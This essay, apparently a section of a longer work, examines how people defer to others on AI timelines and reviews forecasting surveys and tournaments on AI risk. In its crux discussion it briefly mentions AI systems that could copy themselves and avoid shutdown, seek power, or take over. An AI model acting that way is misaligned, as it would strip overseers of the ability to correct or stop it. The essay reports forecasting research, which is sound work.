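Dai asked why researchers had deferred to Yudkowsky in the first place, when people planning to spend their careers on AI safety could surely have studied the main strategic questions for themselves. Benson-Tilsen replied that each of those questions could take a career, and that he had been very young when he started. Dai objected that Yudkowsky had also been young and had begun with far less to build on. Dai suggested other explanations, including Yudkowsky's confident style, a general wish to follow someone, and his organisation's payments to some of the people who agreed with him. Benson-Tilsen accepted that people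 naturally want to follow their group, but said that being paid had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

The conversation then broke down. Dai had taken the praise of Yudkowsky as a defence of deferring to him, but Benson-Tilsen had meant that deferring was harmful even when people chose the best person to defer to. Benson-Tilsen accused Dai of ignoring his corrections and banned him from commenting on his posts, though he later withdrew his harshest criticism of how Dai had read him. Dai acknowledged the misunderstanding but pointed to a sentence in which Benson-Tilsen had written that people did not have to stop deferring, only to say they were doing it.

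That remedy lets people trace a belief to its source, but it does not correct the belief if the source is wrong. Someone also had to examine Yudkowsky's strategy, and Dai says he did so publicly at the time. *Deference Culture in EA*, a post from June 2022, argues that people should defer less as they learn more about a subject. By that standard, a student who entered the field in 2016 had good reason to start from Yudkowsky's priorities, but a researcher with several years' experience in it had less excuse for not weighing Dai's objections.

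## The 2022 survey of whom people defer to on AI timelines

Benson-Tilsen later wished he had told people openly that he was following Yudkowsky. In October 2022 Sam Clarke, who suspected that everyone's AI timelines came from about ten people, asked forum users to say whom they deferred to. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, he worried that people who kept hearing the same views would think the question nearly settled and hold their own timelines too firmly. Friends might also converge on similar dates merely because they talked to one another. And if people didn't discuss how they deferred, they wouldn't have to check whether their approach made sense.

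Clarke launched his survey at Kokotajlo's suggestion. Anyone could answer, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong did. He asked them whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. They could name themselves if they relied on their independent impression.

### Whom the respondents named

Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each with at least about twice as many mentions as anyone ranked below the four. Metaculus and surveys of AI experts got fewer mentions than Clarke had expected. He thought this was good. His reason in the case of the surveys was that many of the experts had given inconsistent answers and had no particular reason to be good at forecasting.

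Clarke also tried a weighted score, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. This changed the order slightly but not the overall picture. Neither count measures how much people deferred. Two respondents who ranked Cotra first would each give her three points, even if one relied on her for nine-tenths of their own timeline and the other for two-fifths.

Some of the people respondents often named also held closely related views. In analysing the data, Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, her biological anchors report, Karnofsky and Christiano in one group, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo on his own. Christiano had helped with Cotra's report, and Karnofsky had called it the forecast he found most informative, so someone who listed all three people might have overestimated how many independent opinions she was relying on.

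Kokotajlo had also used Cotra's model, but with his own inputs. An error in the model's structure would make both their dates unreliable, while an error in one of her inputs would not necessarily affect his. Of the five people respondents named most often, only Yudkowsky had rejected the model altogether.

This partly supports Clarke's suspicion that timelines came from a few people. But he found more variety among the less popular names, and more people who named themselves, than he had expected. He suspected that some of the less popular people deferred to the popular ones, in which case the survey understated how much people deferred.

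To check this, someone would have to ask the people named in the survey whom they themselves deferred to. Cotra has since said that she defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and to engineers there and at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. She said they understand the arguments she considers most important and have much more practical experience with the latest systems than she does. Anyone who still defers to Cotra on timelines is therefore largely deferring to them.

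### What the answers leave open

The respondents chose to take part, so they may not resemble other forum users, let alone everyone whose decisions depend on AI timelines. Clarke thought people with their own views might have been keener to answer, because having an independent impression is "cool". A commenter suggested that Clarke might call the results "Who do people claim to defer to?", since people may also not want to admit to themselves that they lack an independent impression, which anonymity does not prevent.

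It is also unclear what counts as an independent impression. One of Clarke's examples of clear reporting came from an imaginary person who had spent half an hour putting numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of 2030, but didn't know whether to accept all its assumptions. That person could reasonably have named either Cotra or themselves in the survey.

One respondent later wondered whether they had been too eager to claim an independent impression. They wrote that they really had confusion, objections to other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. They thought Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had strongly influenced their timeline, even though they would have given those forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time. If many others did the same, the large number of respondents who named themselves is poor evidence of independent thinking.

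Clarke asked only for names, so the answers don't include reasons for trusting anyone. They also leave out people who react against a forecaster. Another commenter gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who criticizes current AI methods. If he says these methods cannot produce AGI, people who don't take him seriously may respond by expecting AGI even sooner.

A different kind of survey could measure how people defer. One reader of Clarke's original post proposed asking people for a probability, showing them the probability given by an expert in the subject, an expert in something else or a layperson, and then asking again. Researchers could compare the new answers with those people would get by multiplying their own odds by the other person's. The researchers would have to choose claims about which the participants had no earlier evidence, but forum users have usually heard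 a great deal about AI timelines.

### Saying whom you defer to

Clarke wanted people to say that they were following Cotra because she seemed to have thought about the question most, or to admit that they did not know whom to follow. This takes one sentence and lets a listener notice when ten opinions come from two sources. It also lets the listener check whether the source has changed her mind. Cotra had moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 two months before Clarke's post, and people who had been told "Cotra says 2050" rather than just "2050" had a way to find this out.

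Benson-Tilsen recommends the same habit in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) and adds that it helps people discard bad information. A listener who knows that a study is flawed can say so only if the speaker mentions the study.

People may not want to answer, though. One commenter on Clarke's post had spent a year asking others where their timelines came from and often got no reply. The commenter also recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had said AI was about to reach some milestone, mostly because clever people they trusted had said so. The commenter traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, and it came true about a year later. The dozen people had been right to trust Hassabis, but anyone who counted them as separate forecasters had much less evidence than they thought. The story is itself weak evidence, since the commenter no longer remembered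 the milestone.

Naming a source also gives a sceptic something specific to dispute. Benson-Tilsen has no opinion on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but says that if he had one, it would probably rest on trust in some expert. He could not follow a technical argument about the virus without a lot of work, but someone could still change his mind by showing that the expert had made visible mistakes or had often been wrong before. He calls such points cruxes about deference, where a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. Someone who deferred to Cotra might have said they would stop if her assumed rate of algorithmic progress turned out to be badly wrong. They would then have had to reconsider when Epoch AI's figures came out.

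Benson-Tilsen also thinks people should be free to decline a debate and send the critic to the person they trust, so that they don't have to invent reasons. But this leaves a few popular forecasters to answer every objection, and some of them never asked anyone to defer to them. He accepts that it is awkward to ask this of them.

### Exchanging models as well as numbers

Knowing who a date came from isn't enough to judge whether it is any good. In *A Sketch of Good Communication*, Pace (2018) argued that people interested in AI risk spent too much time comparing their years for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI, and too little comparing the models behind those years. He advised two people who disagree to talk until each understands how the other sees the world, and only then to work out what their combined knowledge implies. The date they reach may be earlier or later than both of their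 original dates.

For example, a hardware engineer might think that AGI needs ten orders of magnitude more effective computation than is available today, and that the supply will grow by one order of magnitude a year. A neuroscientist might think that AGI needs only five orders of magnitude more than today, but that the supply will grow by half an order of magnitude a year. Both expect AGI in ten years, so if they compared only dates, they would think they agreed. If they compared models, they might decide that the engineer knows more about how fast the supply will grow and the neuroscientist knows more about how much computation AGI needs. Both would then expect AGI in five years.

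Pace was most critical of people who throw out their own model because it disagrees with an expert's number, since they can no longer notice when something doesn't make sense to them. In *Dangers of deference* (September 2022), Benson-Tilsen makes a related point about new evidence. People who adopt someone else's opinion don't get the details that produced it, so they cannot tell which news should change it. For example, someone who knew Cotra's date but not her model would not know to move the date earlier on learning that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed, and would have to wait for someone else to do it. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that people who expect to defer have less reason to look for evidence.

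He also warns that people often infer an expert's beliefs from what the expert does. If a well-known researcher stopped saving for retirement, admirers might conclude that she expected AGI within a few years, when she had stopped for some other reason. The problems get worse when people choose whom to follow based on how many others already do. A ranking like Clarke's could have this effect if newcomers used it to decide whom to trust.

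A reader of *Dangers of deference* replied that deferring to others saves a lot of effort and probably makes people more accurate, as long as they choose mainstream thinkers over contrarians. This is good advice in an established science, but it is hard to follow on AI timelines because it is hard to say who the mainstream thinkers are. Respondents to Clarke's survey mostly deferred to people from their own small community, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a later median date than Cotra's revised one.

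Exchanging models takes a lot of time. Pace liked to spend an hour or two on it before either person tried to change the other's mind, and accepted that a team with a quick practical decision to make should skip it. Few people could do this with every forecaster they rely on. Both people also need to have a model. If each has only adopted someone else's date, they can talk for hours without either learning where the other's date came from.

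### Stating a view before deferring

Forecasters can also limit how much they defer before they publish a number. In 2026 Greenblatt gave about a 25 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance within five. He said he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to the view he would hold without deferring, to avoid cascades. Allowing for other people's opinions would widen his distribution and make his median later, though those opinions also raise his probability of very short timelines.

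This is especially useful because Cotra now defers to him. If he moved his published figures towards hers, they would partly reflect her own opinion, and she might count that as new evidence.

But a figure "somewhat closer" to his own view is a mixture, and readers cannot work out what went into it. Benson-Tilsen gives clearer advice, which is that anyone who adjusts a probability because of other people's opinions should also publish the unadjusted one. Greenblatt says he finds it hard to separate the two, because his own view came from talking to many different people. He also thinks the difference is small, and if he is right, readers lose little information. However, anyone who quotes his 25 per cent without his explanation will probably present it as his all-things-considered view.

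Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, thinks people should generally state their own views without deferring at all, even if this makes what they say less accurate on average. He argues that constant deference discourages new ideas, produces information cascades, and leaves people with beliefs they can't explain as clearly as the people who first held them.

Deferring to someone else can make individuals more accurate but their group less accurate. Suppose nine people separately estimate the year AGI will arrive, each with a typical error of ten years, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their estimates has a typical error of just over three years. If one of them speaks first and the other eight each move halfway towards her date, each of those eight then has a typical error of about seven years. But the typical error of the group's average rises to nearly six years, because every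 estimate now includes some of her error.

The benefit depends on the nine errors being unrelated. A reader who disagreed with Larsen pointed out that a community's shared assumptions also affect which counterarguments its members look for and how they weigh evidence. If all nine people had learned about AI from the same essays, they could make the same mistake without deferring to one another's dates. The reader preferred that people say clearly which parts of their view they borrowed, and that they take other people's opinions into account when they act.

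Larsen's advice could also make the problem in Clarke's survey worse. If a community respects people who speak from their own view, members have a reason to present borrowed beliefs as their own. Benson-Tilsen tries to prevent this by respecting people who defer openly more than those who pretend not to. He most respects people who solve a problem themselves and publish the solution.

### Whether every researcher needs an independent impression

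Neel Nanda, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, nearly gave up on AI safety because people kept telling him to form his own view of it. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), he recalls thinking that he had to decide before graduating which research was worth doing, even though many clever people disagreed about it. He made progress only after taking a year to do three internships, and then joined the AI company Anthropic to study the inner workings of neural networks.

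Nanda considers several reasons for forming an independent impression. He doubts that it makes a newcomer's beliefs more accurate, because it is easy to find people who are cleverer and have thought about a problem for longer. He agrees that it helps the community to catch mistakes, but would spend at most 5 per cent of his effort on that. He gives more weight to motivation, because he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, and to the many small research decisions that require a clear idea of why the work matters.

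He gives the example of ten good researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer with no way to choose between them should give each a 10 per cent chance of being right. But she will achieve more by picking one at random and working fully within that person's view than by splitting her effort among all ten, even though the one she picks will probably be wrong. Random choice also spreads newcomers across all ten views. If they instead picked the most popular researcher, as Clarke's results suggest many would, most of the other views would get little help.

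In March 2026 a LessWrong user described, half jokingly, a similar plan for AI timelines, which was to assign a forecaster to each face of a die, roll it, and plan a career around the result. The user had reasoned that the forecasters were all cleverer and better informed than they were, so there was no point in judging between them. They later rejected this, partly because someone who defers blindly cannot respond to new evidence, and partly because surveys and prediction markets are only useful if participants think independently.

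Nanda's beliefs about timelines show how gradually someone can move from deferring to thinking independently. He first thought AGI would happen eventually because nature had already produced intelligence. Later, based on the biological anchors method, he expected human-level AI in about thirty years. He believed computation was the main obstacle partly because of the evidence and partly because many smart people thought so.

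He advises people choosing experts to ask whether those experts would find out if they were wrong. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, who can check their proofs. By this standard, AI timelines are a poor subject for deference, since forecasters rarely find out whether they were right. This weakens his argument that newcomers can simply believe whoever has thought about a problem longest, but it does not show that newcomers would do better relying on their own judgment.

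Nanda concludes that nobody has to form an independent impression. He thinks an engineer or research assistant can do excellent work by choosing someone trustworthy and following their advice. He tries to form his own views but defers heavily when making big decisions. A researcher who publishes AI timelines is in a different position, because other people will adopt the forecast.

### Deferring about careers

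In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie says he thinks people who choose a career mainly for the good it can do should investigate their options rather than take the top one on someone else's list. He thinks it is reasonable for a newcomer with a settled career and little spare time to rely on a charity evaluator when donating. His example of too much deference is someone with years of experience who knows of unusual opportunities and spends dozens of hours investigating some of them, but still gives her money to professional grantmakers. He also sees less reason to defer on questions of value, such as how to weigh extra income against lives saved, which experts have often not studied closely.

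Kokotajlo replied that effective altruists may defer no more than other people and just admit it more often. He still wanted more of them to defer less, and said he had been particularly frustrated about AI timelines. Stefan Schubert, another commenter, thought many effective altruists deferred too little. He argued that people naturally give their own beliefs too much weight, and that critics often attack long-standing practices without considering that others have thought about them for longer.

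Savoie answered that some of the most valuable projects had gone ahead against the advice of experienced people. His two examples were Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps to start new charities, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He wrote this in June 2022, and FTX collapsed that November after its leaders had misused customers' money. FTX is therefore no longer a good example of the benefits of ignoring advice, though the people who advised against it may not have foreseen the fraud.

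People can make some career decisions without relying on a date for AGI. *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests looking for a weaker claim that still supports the decision and that a person can judge for herself. A student deciding whether to learn how modern AI works may only need to know that AI is already important, and her choice could be sensible whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But if she is deciding whether to spend six years on a doctorate before starting work on AI safety, the difference between those dates matters a lot, and she will probably have to trust someone else's forecast.

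## Forecasting panels: when AI experts and superforecasters disagree

A student who has to rely on someone else's forecast can consult a panel, where one member's mistake matters less than it would from a single forecaster. The organisers can also put the same questions to people with different qualifications. The Forecasting Research Institute has run panels on AI since 2022, working with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters. It recruits both AI experts and superforecasters, who have forecast accurately on other subjects. In 2022 its AI experts put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 about eight times as high as its superforecasters did, so the student would still have had to decide which group to believe.

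### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the dangers of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Everyone first forecast alone, then argued online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone forecast again after more argument.

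Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay a forecaster for being right. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. It also gave prizes for good written arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar reported these median answers on AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
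| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In relative terms, the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the near future. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', compared with 37 times for extinction by 2050 and 8 times for extinction by 2100.

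The experts and superforecasters didn't disagree mainly about whether AGI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that it would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent, so the experts' figure was still six times as high. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had also accepted that powerful systems were likely but doubted that they would lead to disaster. Tournament participants who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions who live in remote places. Those who gave high estimates replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

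The smallest estimates deserve little trust. In a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) asked whether the experts' high figures might also come from the percentage format. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker in people who had already considered the question or were used to probabilities. The commenter replied that even a much weaker effect could change an estimate a thousandfold.

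Others soon relied on the tournament's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of science against its dangers, treated them as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe but warned that they might be wrong.

### Why the argument changed so few minds

Although the two groups argued for months and could earn money by persuading others, they hardly changed their views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no one will ever check the answer. This explanation fits the finding that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for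 the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

However, people who believe the danger is decades away would also give extreme forecasts only for later dates. The format may have mattered too. One participant recalled many conversations in which both sides learned something, but none in a comment thread. Another wrote that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question, and that their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

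The experts who took part weren't typical of their fields either. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Carlsmith worried about the same kind of selection in his own circle.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent for superforecasters and 0.24 per cent for experts. If people with this skill also predict the distant future more accurately, their lower estimates should be given more weight. But the top fifth included only five AI experts, and superforecasters had an advantage because they were better at predicting one another, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often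 discuss forecasts, so reciprocal scoring may have rewarded them for knowing their colleagues' opinions.

### How the first questions turned out

By September 2025 events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them asked what AI would achieve. Three concerned language models' scores on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth asked when an AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and AI systems did so in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

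| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. How much this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models probably led to all four results, and treating them as a single surprise would favour the experts by only two or three to one.

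Both groups also misjudged the cost of training. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* notes that Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 had already cost $50 million to train in 2022. Participants who gave low forecasts had argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting spending, and that cheaper computation would offset the cost of larger models.

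In fairness to the forecasters, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that GPT-4's cost was still unclear when forecasting closed in October 2022. But they misjudged current spending as well as future spending, since OpenAI had probably already spent more than they expected anyone to spend by 2024. Someone inside OpenAI could have corrected the figure, but an outsider could not, even with an excellent record in forecasting elections.

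The experts were further off than the superforecasters on green technology, so they were not simply better forecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. One explanation is that specialists expect rapid progress in whatever they study, and AI happened to be the field that progressed rapidly.

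Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had almost identical accuracy, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue, although those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to consult a panel, but it did not beat extending the trend.

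The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The institute had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-range fears to trust. The result covers energy and weapons as well as AI, so it does not rule out a link between good forecasts of AI progress and beliefs about AI risk. The AI experts were more accurate about AI than the superforecasters and more worried about it, but this is a single comparison between two groups that differ in many other ways.

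### The search for a crux

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and talked online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

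According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said that arguments made during the project were not what had changed their minds.

The institute thinks misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, which was that survival requires many things to go right. Soares had made the same point against Carlsmith's six steps.

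The participants' main task was to find cruxes that events would settle by 2030. A good crux has to matter to both sides and also be something they can expect to narrow the gap between them. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 1, and both see a 50 per cent chance that an AI will pass some test of dangerous abilities. If it passes, they will move to 30 and 2 per cent, and if it fails, to 10 and 0. The gap will be either 28 or 10 points, which averages 19, the same as today, so they can't expect the test to bring them closer together, however important it is to them.

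They can expect the gap between their forecasts to narrow if they disagree about how likely the test is to be passed. Suppose the sceptic puts the chance of a pass at only 10 per cent, and would move their forecast to 6.4 per cent after a pass and 0.4 per cent after a failure. If the true chance of a pass is 50 per cent, as the concerned person thinks, the expected gap falls to 16.6 points, mostly because the sceptic moves up. If the true chance is 10 per cent, the gap falls to 11 points, because the concerned person moves down. The best cruxes are therefore questions that matter to both sides and that they answer differently.

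Few near-term questions met that standard. The institute expected one of the best to close the 22.7-percentage-point gap by about 1.2 points, or 5 per cent. AI's economic effects and progress in many of its abilities, though often debated, were weak cruxes. One of the stronger cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. If no such ability had appeared by 2030, the concerned group would worry less.

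The groups' other leading cruxes had little in common, so settling one side's main uncertainty would often not change the other side's views. The concerned participants' cruxes were mostly about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

Both sides expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90 per cent chance and the concerned group 88 per cent. They also gave fairly similar chances that AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years by killing many people or making life much worse, with the sceptics at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while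 the concerned group compared the arrival of AI to that of humans, who wiped out many large animals.

The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is a reason to expect AI sooner than they did in the tournament. It is much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, because the two sides in the collaboration already agreed that very capable AI was coming and disagreed about how quickly it would take over.

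Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That is reasonable if the peers would have learned something new, but it also means that some of the disagreement depends on whom each side trusts. In the comments, one reader suggested that the sceptics had an easier task because they could point out that nothing like this had ever happened, while the concerned side had to explain why the future would differ from the past. Another reader agreed that this was probably right, but replied that supporters of an argument should still lose confidence in it when it fails to persuade people chosen for their predictive record.

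### A standing panel and its median

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a longer project, for which it recruited 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy to question about once a month. In the project's 2026 update on timelines, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median forecast for the year it happens is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI must beat the top tenth of professionals at non-physical work, as in the definition Lee cited.

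People who quote 2050 usually leave out the condition. Someone who holds both median views gives only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of the 80 per cent chance that the condition is met. For her, AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050, when the conditional chance passes 62.5 per cent. The forecast also depends on when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. This means the institute doesn't have to decide that itself, but a panellist who thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it should give a later date than the one she expects for the technology.

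In another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Organisations rarely publish a headline number and also warn that it is probably biased. A reader who believes the warning should move the date earlier, but she can't work out from it how far. Experts can underestimate test scores and still be right that AI will take decades to match the best professionals at everything.

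### What researchers answer in surveys

AI Impacts asks far more people, who spend much less time on their answers. It surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), produced the 69-year gap between the forecast dates for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs are made up of tasks. Either many researchers saw a difference that was not stated in the questions, or they answered without comparing the two.

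AI Impacts found this inconsistency because it worded the question in more than one way. A panel that uses only one wording would not reveal a similar inconsistency in its members' beliefs. The surveys are a poor source for a date because they show how easily the forecast can change with the wording.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least concerned. The survey can't show whether not knowing these ideas makes people less concerned, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, and those who find the first arguments weak are likely to stop.

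A median leaves out something different in each of these exercises:

- The tournament's 3 per cent for extinction is the middle answer of 29 AI experts. If the 14 above it had all said 50 per cent, or all said 4, the median would be the same, although the average risk would differ enormously.
- The narrow confidence intervals that the institute gives around its medians describe how well it has located the middle of the group. They don't describe how unsure each member is.
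- The 2050 from the standing panel leaves out the chance that AGI never comes, or comes after 2100.
- AI Impacts' average curve is so wide that its middle 80 per cent runs from a few years to centuries. The single year that people quote from it covers very little of what the respondents thought possible.

### Another test, with more worried forecasters

The superforecasters' mistakes raise the question of whether people with short timelines would have done better. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, invited its readers to forecast the next year. The 421 who answered were mostly early in their careers. Half expected machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that these would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened:

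| Measure at the end of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 matches human experts (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
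| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on most of the test scores, though the table makes them look slightly more accurate than they were. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24 per cent on FrontierMath, so those who answered later had a much better starting point than 2 per cent. They did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost double their forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted. OpenAI also rates the danger that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The forecasters gave only a 30 per cent chance that it would raise this rating from medium to high, which it did.

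The revenue forecasts show how hard it is to learn from one mistake. The survey gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. The real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it rose 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so the error came partly from old data and partly from underestimating growth.

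Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher test scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The later group did very slightly better, a difference that could be due to chance. Two people can also expect the same test results and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks the tests measure little of what AGI requires. A year of benchmark results can't settle that disagreement. Epoch AI sees how much the tests measure as a crucial point of difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027 and was one of Carlsmith's reviewers, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades.

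### Choosing between two kinds of authority

Goldman's questions for a novice help only a little here. The two groups have equal records overall. The experts have a better record on AI progress, but that record covers only a few related questions, and no one has a record on whether advanced AI would kill everyone. Both groups may also be biased. The experts came disproportionately from a movement that worries about extinction, while the superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions in which dramatic change is rare.

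An outsider can therefore trust different people on different parts of the question. She has some reason to prefer the experts' view of how fast AI will improve, or to extend the trend herself, since neither group did better than trend extrapolation. For the later steps, she has to judge the arguments or give both groups some weight.

If she gives weight to both groups, her estimate depends almost entirely on how much she trusts the concerned group, because its number is so much larger. If she weights the collaboration's final medians of 20 and 0.12 per cent equally, the average is about 10 per cent. If she gives the concerned group only a tenth of the weight, it is about 2 per cent. Making the sceptics' figure ten times lower would barely change either answer, so the sceptics can change her estimate much only by persuading her to trust the concerned group less.

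Some decisions don't require choosing between the two groups' forecasts. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the main threats to humanity. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, though their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold. When the institute asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these threats, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. They seem to have favoured AI in the first question because they thought work on its risks was underfunded, not because they thought it was the greatest danger. A donor with $10,000 can therefore give to work on AI risk without deciding which forecast is right. An official considering whether to restrict AI development does have to decide, because a restriction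 may be justified if the chance of extinction from AI is 3 per cent but not if it is 0.38 per cent.

### Planning for many dates at once

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should stop trying to work out which expert is right about AI timelines, because well-informed people disagree so much that anyone who expects AI within a narrow range of years must assume that many equally capable people are mistaken. Most forecasters also have wide distributions. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but when Ord wrote, the middle 80 per cent of Kokotajlo's distribution for AI as good as top experts at nearly all thinking tasks ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, and his middle 80 per cent ran from three years to a century ahead.

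Ord's threshold is AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. One reader objected that this is too vague for anyone to tell when it has been crossed. Ord replied that anyone using a precise milestone would also have to forecast how it relates to the dangers people are planning for.

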